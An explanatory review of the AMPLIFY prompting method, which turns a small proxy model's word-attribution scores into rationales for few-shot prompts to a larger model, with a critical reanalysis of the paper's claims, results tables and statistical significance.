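# AMPLIFY: using post hoc explanations to improve language model performance

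## Why give explanations to a language model instead of a person?

AMPLIFY is a method for making a large language model answer more accurately by changing only its prompt. It computes which words in an example question most influenced a small model, writes those words into a sentence, and adds the sentence to a much larger model's prompt. *Post Hoc Explanations of Language Models Can Improve Language Models* (Krishna, Ma et al., 2023) introduced the method, whose full name is Amplifying Model Performance by Leveraging In-Context Learning with Post Hoc Explanations. The six researchers, from Harvard, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, the University of California, Irvine, and Google, presented the work at NeurIPS 2023, a major machine-learning conference.

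The large model, called the target model, is OpenAI's GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 in the experiments. The small one, called the proxy model, is GPT-2 or BERT. Each proxy has a little over 100 million parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

### Prompts with and without reasons

A language model can pick up a new task from solved examples in its prompt, with no further training. This is called in-context learning. A few-shot prompt contains several solved examples followed by the real question.

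The examples in a prompt can come with or without reasons. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with an arithmetic problem: Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, so how many does he have now? An answer-only prompt gives this question and the answer, 11. A chain-of-thought prompt also shows the working, in which 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls, and 5 plus 6 makes 11. Both prompts end with a new problem about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. In the illustration, the model answers 27 after the answer-only prompt, but works through the steps and correctly answers 9 after the chain-of-thought prompt.

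Step-by-step working is one kind of rationale, which is any text in a prompt that explains why an example has its answer. Including eight examples with working more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The working helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more, and on the easiest one-step problems it either helped very little or reduced accuracy.

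AMPLIFY's rationales contain much less detail than these. For a sentence that praises the film *RRR* for its great story and amazing visuals, Krishna and colleagues propose a rationale that lists "great" and "amazing" as important cues to the sentiment but includes no reasoning steps.

### What explanations were for

The words come from a post hoc explanation, an account of a model's prediction computed after the model has made it. For text, this is usually a list of attribution scores, one per word, that measure how much each word influenced the model's score for a given label. Two main families of methods compute these scores.

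Perturbation methods change the input and watch the output. LIME and SHAP are the best known, and Ye and Durrett (2021), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, describe the procedure the two share. The method hides some of the words behind a mask, records the model's output, and repeats this for many different maskings. It then fits a simple linear model to the results:

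g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if word i is visible and 0 if it is masked. The fitted weight φᵢ is the attribution score of word i. LIME and SHAP differ in how heavily they count each masked version in the fit. Neither requires access to the model's internals, but both require running the model many times.

Gradient methods instead compute ∂f(x)_y/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the model's score for label y changes as the numerical representation of word i changes. A large value means the score is sensitive to that word. This takes far fewer runs but requires access to the model's internals. OpenAI did not offer that access for GPT-3, so AMPLIFY uses a proxy model.

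Different methods can produce quite different explanations of the same prediction. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) compared the top 10 percent of words chosen by each of seven methods in a sentiment task. Any two methods shared between 11 and 49 percent of their choices, compared with 10 percent for random choices.

Post hoc explanations were intended for people. Himabindu Lakkaraju, the last-named author of the AMPLIFY paper, describes the standard case in *Community Perspective*, an interview with AI2050, a fellowship program she belongs to. A doctor or loan officer sees which factors produced a prediction and can then decide whether to override it. Engineers also use explanations to find faults, such as a model's reliance on features with no causal link to the outcome, and *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, a 2022 overview, surveys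 this use.

Researchers judge such explanations mainly by their faithfulness and simulatability. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relied on. Researchers often test it by removing the highest-scoring words and checking whether the prediction changes. Simulatability is whether reading the explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. Attribution scores have a poor record on simulatability. Pruthi and colleagues gave 30 crowdworkers movie reviews with a model's predictions and highlighted words, then had them guess its output on new reviews. Workers who saw LIME's highlights guessed right 68 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for those who saw randomly chosen highlights. With so few workers the difference was not statistically significant, but LIME's highlights showed no sign of helping.

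The comparison in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) bears more directly on AMPLIFY because it turned attribution scores into sentences. Hong and Roth had three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answer questions about Wikipedia passages. A separate model, GPT-5-mini, then predicted each model's answer to a second question on the same passage, once without and once with an explanation of the first answer. They did this for 1,204 pairs of questions and counted how often the prediction exactly matched the model's answer.

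| Explanation given to the predictor | Change in exact matches, percentage points |
|---|---|
| The most influential word | −1.1 to +0.6 |
| The most influential sentence | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| The model's own chain of thought | +18.4 to +24.0 |

For one of the three models, Llama 3, Hong and Roth also tried a randomly chosen sentence. It gave a gain of only 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the top-ranked sentence, so attribution does pick more useful sentences than random choice. But the predictor never saw the passage, so a sentence copied from it provides facts from the passage as well as information about the model. The sentence result also depends on which model is predicting. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini, the gain for Llama 3 fell to 3.9 points, while chain of thought still gave 17.9.

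The weak result for single words raises some doubt about AMPLIFY, because its rationales are lists of words. Adding a second and third word helped only slightly. But Hong and Roth measured how well one model predicts another's answers, whether or not those answers were correct. A list of words could help a model answer correctly even if it didn't help with that kind of prediction.

### Two complaints about human-written rationales

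Krishna and colleagues wanted an alternative to chain-of-thought prompting for two reasons. People have to write the rationales, which becomes expensive as the range of tasks grows, and the rationales sometimes reduce accuracy.

The complaint about cost was the weaker of the two, even in 2023. Wei and colleagues had presented prompting as cheaper than writing thousands of rationales to train a model, and they used the same eight examples for four of their five math benchmarks. Writing good examples still takes skill. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) noted in *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models* that accuracy on one symbolic reasoning task differed by up to 28.2 percent depending on who had written the examples.

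But Zhang and colleagues also proposed a remedy, Auto-CoT, which sorts a dataset's questions into clusters, picks a representative question from each, and has GPT-3 write the reasoning after the instruction "Let's think step by step." On ten benchmarks it matched or beat hand-written examples. Two of the ten, CommonsenseQA and Coin Flip, are also among the seven main tasks in the AMPLIFY paper, so it is surprising that Krishna and colleagues write there that there are "largely no solutions" to the limits of chain-of-thought prompting. They compared AMPLIFY only with answer-only prompts and hand-written chains of thought, though Auto-CoT would have been a natural comparison. The effort of writing examples by hand has since largely gone away, because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, simply asking a model for its reasoning steps superseded worked examples.

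The complaint about accuracy had better support. In Krishna and colleagues' experiments, chain-of-thought prompts scored below answer-only prompts in 5 of 14 combinations of model and task. The largest drop was on Ruin Names, where the model has to spot a humorous edit to the name of an artist or film. GPT-3.5's accuracy on this task fell from 69.6 to 62.9 percent.

*The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) had found similarly uneven results with four models and three datasets. One OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, improved on all three datasets when it explained before answering, and its score on one rose from 72.0 to 86.9 percent. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, its predecessor InstructGPT dropped from 56.8 to 41.8 percent when it explained first, but scored 59.4 percent when the explanation came after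 the answer.

Later work supports a narrower version of this complaint. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) concluded that chain of thought helps mainly on math and symbolic reasoning. On one of its softer reasoning benchmarks, asking for reasoning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 79.3 to 91.4 but lowered GPT-4o Mini's from 77.7 to 70.3. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) tested a preregistered prediction that chain of thought would hurt performance on tasks needing few sequential steps, and found no such harm. Chain of thought can lower scores, but the losses seem to depend on the model and task, and they give no general reason to avoid written reasoning.

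### A different use for an explanation

AMPLIFY addresses both complaints by having a program write the rationales from attribution scores. The rationales are now meant for the target model, and they succeed if it gets more answers right, whether or not a person can understand them. The scores come from the proxy model, so the rationales do not describe the model that receives them.

The AMPLIFY paper gives three versions of its claim to novelty. The abstract calls the work "one of the first attempts" to show the potential of post hoc explanations for making large language models more effective. The introduction calls it the first to explore using these explanations to improve such models, and the related-work section repeats that claim with the qualifier "to the best of our knowledge." The abstract's version is about right, because several groups had already used explanations to improve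 models or to instruct them.

Earlier work had used explanations in training. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) trained networks so that their attribution scores had desirable properties such as smoothness, and reported better performance on image, gene-expression and health data. Pruthi and colleagues gave one model's explanations to another, training a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" with or without the teacher's most important words marked in the training examples. With 1,000 examples, marking words by the teacher's attention weights raised the student's agreement with the teacher from 91.5 to 93.9 percent, while marking words chosen by LIME made no difference. The setup resembles AMPLIFY's because the student saw explanations only for its training examples, not the test questions. But Pruthi and colleagues trained the student,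 whereas AMPLIFY only prompts its model, and they measured agreement with the teacher even when the teacher was wrong.

Ye and Durrett's 2021 paper is the most serious challenge to AMPLIFY's claim to be first. They computed LIME and SHAP scores for RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and trained a small classifier on those scores to predict when RoBERTa's answers were wrong. On questions with misleading sentences added, the system could then answer only the quarter it ranked as most reliable. It scored 92.3 on that quarter, measured by word overlap with the correct answers, against 82.9 for a similar classifier without attribution scores. So post hoc explanations had already improved the results of a language model that its users could not retrain, by helping to choose which answers to return rather than by changing the answers. Whether RoBERTa counts as a *large* language model depends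 on the period. Hase and Bansal's *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (2021) used it as the representative of that class.

Hase and Bansal had also argued that explanations are most promising as part of the model's input. Their system looked up human-written explanations of past examples and supplied them alongside each new question. On an artificial task it reached over 95 percent accuracy, while models without explanations stayed below 65 percent, but it brought no improvement on three real datasets. One possible reason they give is that a large model may already contain, or be able to infer, any information a person could give it in an explanation. This concern applies fairly strongly to AMPLIFY, because the key words in its rationales already appear in the example question, so the rationales can only emphasize them.

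Earlier work had also put explanations into few-shot prompts. *Can language models learn from explanations in context?* (Lampinen and colleagues, 2022) examined the practice, and Krishna and colleagues cite it together with the chain-of-thought paper as evidence that human-written rationales help. Small models had also supplied key words to large ones. In *Guiding Large Language Models via Directional Stimulus Prompting*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2023) trained a small model to produce key words for each news article that ChatGPT had to summarize, and gained 1 to 2 points on standard measures of overlap with a reference summary. Those key words were guesses at what a good summary would mention, learned from reference summaries and from rewards for better output, rather than explanations of a prediction.

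AMPLIFY appears to have been the first paper to combine three steps: computing attribution scores on one model, writing them out as rationales for the solved examples in a few-shot prompt, and testing whether a much larger, unmodified model then answers more accurately. This is a real contribution, but a narrower one than the paper's introduction claims. The broader aim of using explanations to improve models has since become an established line of research. *IMPACTX* (2025), which applies the idea to image classifiers, describes it as an emerging aim of the field.

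AMPLIFY has a larger role in Krishna's doctoral dissertation, *From Understanding to Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which has three parts. The first, where explanations are meant for people, shows that training a model to resist attacks can make it harder to offer people manageable ways of changing an unfavorable decision. The second turns to improving models and presents AMPLIFY as a way to produce rationales at scale without human annotation. The third shows that naively prompting a model repeatedly can make its answers less truthful. According to the abstract, automatic explanations can also guide complex models toward "more coherent and well-founded reasoning." This claim goes beyond the 2023 experiments, which measured the accuracy of final answers and offered only a few sample responses as evidence about the reasoning behind them.

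## How does AMPLIFY turn word scores into a prompt?

AMPLIFY builds one prompt for each task and reuses it for every test question. It builds the prompt in four steps: choosing a proxy model, selecting examples, scoring the words in those examples, and writing the prompt. A program can carry out all four, but someone first has to supply a validation set of questions with correct answers. The target model then answers the whole set once, because AMPLIFY builds the prompt from the questions the target gets wrong.

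### Step 1: choosing a proxy model

AMPLIFY needs a proxy because GPT-3's internals are closed. Krishna and colleagues argue that even with access, computing gradients for a model of that size would take a lot of computation. GPT-2 has about 125 million parameters, 1,400 times fewer than GPT-3, and BERT has about 110 million. The proxy can be an off-the-shelf model or one fine-tuned for the task (trained further on labelled examples). The main experiments used fine-tuned GPT-2.

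LIME or SHAP would have worked directly on the target model, but they require many queries. In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) estimate that explaining 50 examples for GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, with 1,000 altered versions of each, takes 50,000 queries and costs upwards of $100. But AMPLIFY explains only the examples in its prompt, and the paper's experiments used prompts of five and ten examples. Explaining ten would cost roughly $20 at those prices, so cost alone is a weak reason for using a proxy.

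### Step 2: selecting the examples

AMPLIFY keeps only the validation questions that the target model answered wrongly. It then ranks them by the misclassification confidence score (MCS), which comes from the proxy. The paper writes y for the wrong label and ŷ for the true one, the reverse of the usual convention. With w for the wrong label that the proxy predicts, t for the true label, and f(x) for the proxy's probabilities on question x, the definition is:

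MCS(x) = f(x)_w − f(x)_t

Suppose the target model has labelled the film sentence from the paper, "RRR movie has a great story and amazing visuals," as negative. Suppose also that the proxy gives "negative" a probability of 0.85 and "positive" 0.15. The MCS is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70. If the proxy gives the wrong label 0.55 and the true label 0.45 on another sentence that the target misread, that sentence scores only 0.10, and the film sentence ranks above it. (These probabilities are invented for illustration.)

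The top s examples go into the prompt. Krishna and colleagues reason that the target model will learn most from the worst errors, shown with their corrections. However, the MCS measures how badly the *proxy* erred and doesn't include the target's own confidence, so an example that the target got only slightly wrong can rank first.

The formula also depends on the proxy being wrong. When the proxy is right, its predicted label is the true label, so the score, taken literally, is zero. Such an example would enter the prompt only if the target and proxy shared fewer than s errors, so normally both models have failed on every example in the prompt.

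### Step 3: scoring the words

AMPLIFY then uses the proxy to compute an attribution score for each token, a word or part of a word that a language model processes as one unit. It computes these scores for the true label, even though the proxy predicted a different one.

Inside the model, each token i is a list of numbers xᵢ, its embedding. The gradient gᵢ contains one rate of change for each of those numbers:

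gᵢ = ∂f(x)_t / ∂xᵢ

The paper compares several ways of reducing this list to a single score:

| Method | Score of token i |
|---|---|
| Vanilla Gradients | ‖gᵢ‖, the overall size of the gradient |
| Gradient × Input (the default) | gᵢ · xᵢ, the gradient multiplied by the embedding, entry by entry, and summed |
| Contrastive versions of both | the same, with gᵢ replaced by ∂(f(x)_t − f(x)_w) / ∂xᵢ |

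The choice matters because a gradient's size is never negative, so, as *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) points out, it doesn't show whether a word counts for or against a label. In an invented example with two-number embeddings, "amazing" has the embedding (1.0, 0.5) and the gradient (0.4, 0.2), while "story" has the embedding (1.0, −0.5) and the gradient (−0.6, 0.2). If size means the sum of the absolute values, as in Yin and Neubig's version, "amazing" scores 0.6 and "story" 0.8. Under Gradient × Input, "amazing" scores 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 and "story" scores −0.6 − 0.1 = −0.7. Vanilla Gradients would therefore list "story" as the better clue to a positive review, while Gradient × Input correctly shows that this proxy treats it as evidence against one.

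The contrastive versions look for words that favor one output over another. Yin and Neubig give the example of GPT-2 continuing "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking." Plain Gradient × Input usually gives most credit to the word just before the prediction, here "from." Asking why the model chose "barking" instead of "crying" highlights "dog," and asking why it chose "barking" instead of "walking" highlights "stop." In their tests on sentences where a known word determines which continuation is grammatical, contrastive scores identified that word more reliably than ordinary scores, which did not always beat random ones. Yin and Neubig use contrastive scores to explain why a model preferred its own prediction to an alternative, whereas AMPLIFY uses them to find evidence for the alternative.

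AMPLIFY then averages the token scores within each word. If the proxy splits "visuals" into "visual" and "s," with scores of 0.5 and 0.1, the word's score is 0.3. The k words with the highest scores become the key words. The standard setting is k = 5, and the experiments also used 2 and 7.

### Step 4: building the prompt

A fixed template turns the key words into a rationale. It lists them and adds that they "are important clues to predict [Label] as the correct answer," with the true label filled in. Each example appears as the question, the rationale and the label, in that order, and the new question comes last. A short prompt with two examples and three key words each might read:

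> Sentence: RRR movie has a great story and amazing visuals.
> The key words: great, amazing and visuals are important clues to predict positive as the correct answer.
> Answer: positive
>
> Sentence: The plot drags and every joke falls flat.
> The key words: drags, falls and flat are important clues to predict negative as the correct answer.
> Answer: negative
>
> Sentence: A clumsy script wastes a fine cast.

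Only the first sentence comes from the paper, and the key words here were chosen by hand to show the format. The template suits longer questions better, because with the standard five key words, the rationale for the nine-word film sentence would list more than half of its words, probably including one or two filler words.

The template's wording has some effect on accuracy. Questions in the Causal Judgment task ask how a typical person would answer, and a template saying that "a typical person would respond with" the label raised GPT-3's accuracy on that task from 60.5 to 63.1 percent. Krishna and colleagues saw no effect from small changes, such as changes to punctuation.

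### The key words that the target model writes

The new question has no rationale, because AMPLIFY runs the proxy only on the examples. The target model continues the pattern in the prompt, so it writes its own list of key words for the new question and then answers it.

The paper's main illustration comes from Causal Judgment. A machine short-circuits only when a black wire and a red wire touch its battery at the same time. The black wire is sometimes supposed to touch the battery, but the red wire never is. One day both wires touch it together, and the machine short-circuits. Did the red wire cause the short circuit? In *Causal Stories*, an online collection of such scenarios with people's judgments, 72 percent of 25 respondents answered yes.

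GPT-3.5 answered this question incorrectly with both an answer-only prompt and a chain-of-thought prompt. With the AMPLIFY prompt, it answered correctly and cited clues such as "red wire" and "never supposed." The examples in the prompt listed single words, so GPT-3.5 had followed the general form of the rationales but filled it with its own phrases. Krishna and colleagues conclude that the rationales help a model use information it would otherwise miss.

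That is plausible because an AMPLIFY prompt, unlike an answer-only prompt, makes the model restate parts of the question before answering. Here it restated the rule that the red wire had broken. But the reply alone doesn't show that the phrases led to the answer. Nobody computed attribution scores for GPT-3.5 on this question, so "never supposed" is only text the model generated in the style of an explanation.

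The paper's other example shows the difficulty more clearly. A CommonsenseQA question asks what people only have, "unlike a spider and its many observers," and the correct option is "two eyes." The chain-of-thought reply chose "brains." After the AMPLIFY prompt, GPT-3.5 chose correctly and named "eyes" as the most important clue. But "eyes" appears only in the correct option, not in the question, so naming it as a clue comes close to stating the answer. The model may have chosen the option before the clue.

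### Whose reasoning do the key words describe?

The key words in the examples come from the proxy, not the target model. They are the words that contributed most to the proxy's score for a label it did not predict, so they do not explain the proxy's answer.

Such words can still be useful. A proxy might correctly treat "amazing" as good evidence for a positive review but misclassify the review because of something else in the sentence. "Amazing" would then still be a sensible key word. This depends on the proxy having learned something about the task, and even the fine-tuned proxies scored close to chance on several tasks.

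Vanilla Gradients has a further problem on tasks with two possible answers. If the proxy's two probabilities add up to 1, raising one lowers the other by the same amount, so the gradients for the true and wrong labels differ only in sign. Vanilla Gradients ignores signs, so it produces the same key words for both labels. The words behind the proxy's mistake would then appear in the rationale as clues to the correct answer. Gradient × Input separates the two labels, which is another reason to prefer it.

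*Self-AMPLIFY* (2024), a later variant for small language models, avoids the mismatch between models by removing the proxy. It computes attribution scores on the target model, or gives the target the correct answer and prompts it for the most important key words or a step-by-step explanation. The rationales then come from the same model they are used to prompt, though they still justify an answer supplied from outside.

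Liu and colleagues found that a small model's explanations can often replace a large model's, in a paper accepted at ACL 2026, a major conference on language processing. They used LIME and SHAP, which fit simple models to a language model's outputs, and measured fidelity by how often a simple model gave the same output as the large model. Simple models fitted to the cheaper small model achieved over 90 percent of the fidelity of those fitted to the large model, at about 11 percent of the cost.

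The cost figure is close to a best case because it applies to GPT-4o, the most expensive model Liu and colleagues explained, with the proxies running on local hardware. When they accessed the proxies through paid services, explaining GPT-4o on MMLU, a set of exam questions, cost 29 percent of the full price on average. The fidelity figure also depends partly on a screening test. Before using a proxy on a task, they compared its explanations with the large model's own on up to 50 inputs, and accepted the proxy only if a statistical test showed that it reached 90 percent of the large model's fidelity. Even then, they used the proxy's explanation only for inputs on which the two models gave the same answer, and paid for the large model's explanation otherwise.

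AMPLIFY has no comparable safeguards, and its proxies are much weaker. Liu and colleagues used proxies with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, 4 to 64 times as many as GPT-2. They also require both models to agree. AMPLIFY's examples would usually pass that check, because two models that are both wrong on a two-option task have given the same answer. But Liu and colleagues require agreement because they explain the answer the models share, whereas AMPLIFY explains the answer both models rejected. Their result therefore supports borrowing explanations from a smaller model in general, but it doesn't show that AMPLIFY's use of them is sound.

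They also used proxy explanations to improve GPT-4o's prompts, which is closer to AMPLIFY's purpose. In one experiment, they removed the least important examples from few-shot prompts as long as GPT-4o kept at least 90 percent of its original performance. In another, they added harmful examples until its accuracy fell below 80 percent, then deleted every example with a negative attribution score.

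| | Random deletion | Proxy explanations | GPT-4o's own explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples removed, average of eight tasks (%) | 45.9 | 55.4 | 60.5 |
| Accuracy after removing harmful examples: SST, film reviews (%) | 87.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 |
| The same: HellaSwag, sentence completion (%) | 88.4 | 93.5 | 93.7 |
| The same: PIQA, physical common sense (%) | 79.6 | 90.7 | 91.5 |

In the experiment on harmful examples, the proxies' explanations did almost as well as GPT-4o's own. On prompt compression, their improvement over random deletion was about two-thirds as large as that of GPT-4o's explanations. But both experiments scored whole examples to decide which to delete, and picking five informative words from a question, as AMPLIFY does, requires finer distinctions. Liu and colleagues also warn that small and large models may diverge on problems that require difficult reasoning, such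 as complex symbolic logic, and AMPLIFY's tasks include judging whether arguments are logically valid.

Gradient scores can favor words that people would not choose as evidence. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) applied Gradient × Input and a related method to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. They compared the results with the words that human annotators selected as evidence and those the models selected when asked. The highest-scoring tokens were often structural ones, such as the marker that opens a text. In news articles about forced labor, the attribution methods also favored dates, places and source labels such as "Reuters," while people chose words like "victims" and "poverty." Masking the few tokens that Gradient × Input ranked highest changed the models' predictions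 less than masking the words the models had selected themselves.

Those models are far larger than GPT-2, and Brandl and Eberle gave them written instructions instead of fine-tuning them, so the finding may not fully carry over. A marker that is not a word also could not easily end up in an AMPLIFY rationale, but repeated wording could. Every Causal Judgment question opens with the same sentence about how a typical person would answer, and multiple-choice questions repeat the same option letters. The AMPLIFY paper does not report how often its key words came from such repeated wording.

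## How much did accuracy improve, and how firm are the numbers?

Krishna and colleagues tested AMPLIFY on seven tasks. Five come from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 tasks, and the other two are CommonsenseQA and a synthetic task called Coin Flip. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), no language model had outperformed the average human rater on the BIG-Bench Hard tasks when the benchmark's creators chose them.

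| Task | What the model has to do | Answer options |
|---|---|---|
| Snarks | Pick the sarcastic one of two nearly identical sentences | 2 |
| Causal Judgment | Predict how a typical person would answer a question about causes in a short story | 2 |
| Ruin Names | Find the edit that makes the name of an artist or film funny | 4 |
| Formal Fallacies | Decide whether an argument follows logically from its premises | 2 |
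| Salient Translation Error Detection | Identify the type of error in an English translation of a German sentence | 6 |
| CommonsenseQA | Answer a question that requires everyday knowledge | 5 |
| Coin Flip | Work out whether a coin is still heads up after several people have flipped it or left it alone | 2 |

GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 each answered every task with three kinds of prompt: answer-only, chain-of-thought and AMPLIFY. The chain-of-thought rationales came from earlier papers.

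### The main results

| Accuracy (%) | GPT-3: answer-only | GPT-3: chain of thought | GPT-3: AMPLIFY | GPT-3.5: answer-only | GPT-3.5: chain of thought | GPT-3.5: AMPLIFY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snarks | 52.7 | 61.1 | 80.5 | 75.0 | 69.4 | 91.6 |
| Causal Judgment | 55.2 | 55.2 | 60.5 | 57.8 | 63.1 | 76.3 |
| Ruin Names | 64.0 | 62.9 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 62.9 | 77.5 |
| Formal Fallacies | 53.6 | 50.8 | 60.1 | 51.4 | 54.6 | 59.9 |
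| Salient Translation | 48.2 | 50.2 | 51.7 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 60.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 69.3 | 72.6 | 73.5 | 75.7 | 75.2 | 77.9 |
| Coin Flip | 54.7 | 63.3 | 65.7 | 52.9 | 61.0 | 65.3 |
| Average | 56.8 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 60.8 | 62.9 | 72.7 |

The paper gives GPT-3's average chain-of-thought score as 58.0, but the seven scores average 59.4. Using the correct average reduces AMPLIFY's lead over chain-of-thought prompting on GPT-3 from 9.2 points to 7.8.

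AMPLIFY scored higher than both answer-only and chain-of-thought prompting in all 14 combinations of model and task. Gains over answer-only prompting averaged 10.4 points for GPT-3 and 11.9 for GPT-3.5, and ranged from 2.2 points (CommonsenseQA with GPT-3.5) to 27.8 (Snarks with GPT-3). In the abstract, Krishna and colleagues report gains of "about 10-25%," evidently meaning percentage points, because they describe 91.6 against 75.0 on Snarks as 16 percent better. The averages only just reach the bottom of that range. Only 7 of the 14 gains over answer-only prompting are 10 points or more, as are 5 of the 14 over chain-of-thought prompting. A fairer summary would be "about 10 points on average, with wide variation between tasks."

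Some of the paper's comparison figures also need care. It lists the score from random guessing on Formal Fallacies as 25 percent, but the task has two options, so guessing scores 50. As *Effectiveness of Chain-of-Thought in Distilling Reasoning Capability from Large Language Models* (2025) notes, the task tests whether language models can distinguish valid arguments from fallacies. GPT-3.5's answer-only score of 51.4 gives almost no sign that it could. With AMPLIFY it was still only 10 points above guessing and 31 points below the average human rater. On Snarks, Krishna and colleagues call GPT-3.5's 91.6 percent state of the art, but GPT-3.5 had already passed the previous best they list, 71.3, with an answer-only prompt.

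### Tasks where AMPLIFY helped less

The paper's appendix covers four more tasks.

| Accuracy (%) | Answer-only | Chain of thought | AMPLIFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 22.7 | 43.5 | 27.4 |
| Word Sorting (alphabetical order) | 37.8 | 43.1 | 43.6 |
| Disambiguation QA (what a pronoun refers to) | 66.6 | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| Hyperbaton (the order of adjectives) | 68.5 | 77.4 | 79.7 |

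On GSM8K, AMPLIFY gained 4.7 points over answer-only prompting, while chain-of-thought prompting gained 20.8. Krishna and colleagues expected this because math problems need multi-step reasoning, which attribution scores are not designed to explain. They present AMPLIFY as "a superior alternative for tasks requiring complex language understanding," not as a replacement for chain-of-thought prompting. On Word Sorting, AMPLIFY beat chain-of-thought prompting by only half a point. They say the margin is small because sorting depends on how words are spelled, not on what they mean.

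Both explanations are plausible, but they don't fit all the results. Coin Flip also requires tracking a state through several steps, yet AMPLIFY beat chain-of-thought prompting on it with both models. The weak results on GSM8K and Word Sorting may also have a simpler cause. AMPLIFY relies on the proxy's probabilities for a fixed set of labels, such as "positive" and "negative," but the answer to a GSM8K problem can be any number, and the answer to a sorting problem is a whole list. The appendix doesn't explain how the proxy scored answers like these.

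### How many questions were there?

The paper gives no error bars or test-set sizes, but several of the sizes can be inferred from its scores. Every Snarks score in the main table is a multiple of 1/36, such as 75.0 percent (27 of 36) and 91.6 percent (33 of 36). By the same reasoning, Causal Judgment must have had about 38 test questions, Ruin Names 89 and Salient Translation 199. The full Snarks and Causal Judgment tasks have 178 and 187 questions, so Krishna and colleagues probably set aside 20 percent of each for testing.

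GPT-3.5's 16.6-point gain on Snarks therefore amounts to a difference of six questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual formula for error bars makes them too narrow on small test sets, and recommends the Wilson interval instead. For Snarks, this method gives overlapping 95 percent intervals of about 78 to 97 for AMPLIFY and 59 to 86 for answer-only prompting.

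Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference. Both prompts were tested on the same questions, so a paired test, which considers only the questions that one prompt got right and the other got wrong, would be more sensitive. The paper doesn't give results for each question, but its totals show that AMPLIFY got six more right than the answer-only prompt. It might, for example, have corrected six errors and introduced none, or corrected nine and introduced three.

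The table below shows results from the exact version of this test, McNemar's test, for the best and worst cases for AMPLIFY. They were calculated from the paper's printed percentages and do not appear in the paper itself. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two prompts were equally good, and researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05.

| Task and model | Correct answers, answer-only → AMPLIFY | p-value, best case | p-value, worst case |
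|---|---|---|---|
| Snarks, GPT-3 | 19 → 29 of 36 | 0.002 | 0.06 |
| Snarks, GPT-3.5 | 27 → 33 of 36 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Causal Judgment, GPT-3 | 21 → 23 of 38 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Causal Judgment, GPT-3.5 | 22 → 29 of 38 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Ruin Names, GPT-3 | 57 → 70 of 89 | <0.001 | 0.09 |
| Ruin Names, GPT-3.5 | 62 → 69 of 89 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Salient Translation, GPT-3 | 96 → 103 of 199 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
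| Salient Translation, GPT-3.5 | 86 → 121 of 199 | <0.001 | 0.01 |

Only the last result's p-value stays below 0.05 in every case. The best cases assume that AMPLIFY never turned a right answer into a wrong one, which is unlikely because a new prompt can change many answers in both directions. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared the errors that Llama 3.1 8B made on GSM8K with no examples and with eight. The two accuracies were almost identical, yet the model missed 92 questions only without examples and 91 only with them. For Snarks with GPT-3.5, a single new error would raise the p-value from 0.03 to 0.07.

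The other three test sets must be larger, because some of their scores differ by only 0.1 points, which requires at least 500 questions each. At that size, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 6 points, so the gains on Coin Flip (11.0 and 12.4 points) and Formal Fallacies (6.5 and 8.5) are probably real. The gains on CommonsenseQA (4.2 and 2.2) are less certain.

The averages give every task the same weight, so the smallest test sets affect them as much as the largest. Without Snarks and Causal Judgment, the average gain falls from 10.4 to 8.0 points for GPT-3 and from 11.9 to 9.7 for GPT-3.5. Even so, accuracy rose in all 14 comparisons, which would be surprising if AMPLIFY made no difference. The small test sets leave much more doubt about how much AMPLIFY helped on a given task than about whether it helped.

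### Which settings produced the headline figures?

Krishna and colleagues tried four combinations of k, the number of key words in each rationale, and s, the number of examples in the prompt.

| Average accuracy over the seven tasks (%) | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| k = 2, s = 5 | 60.4 | 66.0 |
| k = 5, s = 5 | 64.5 | 69.4 |
| k = 5, s = 10 | 66.7 | 72.6 |
| k = 7, s = 10 | 67.1 | 72.3 |
| Main results | 67.2 | 72.7 |

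The paper reports using five key words for its main results. But for every task, the main result equals or exceeds the best score among the four combinations. In three cases (Ruin Names with GPT-3 and CommonsenseQA with both models), it matches the score for seven key words, not five. In another three, it is slightly higher than any score in the settings table. The Coin Flip figures match those from a contrastive version of the attribution method, although the stated default is Gradient × Input.

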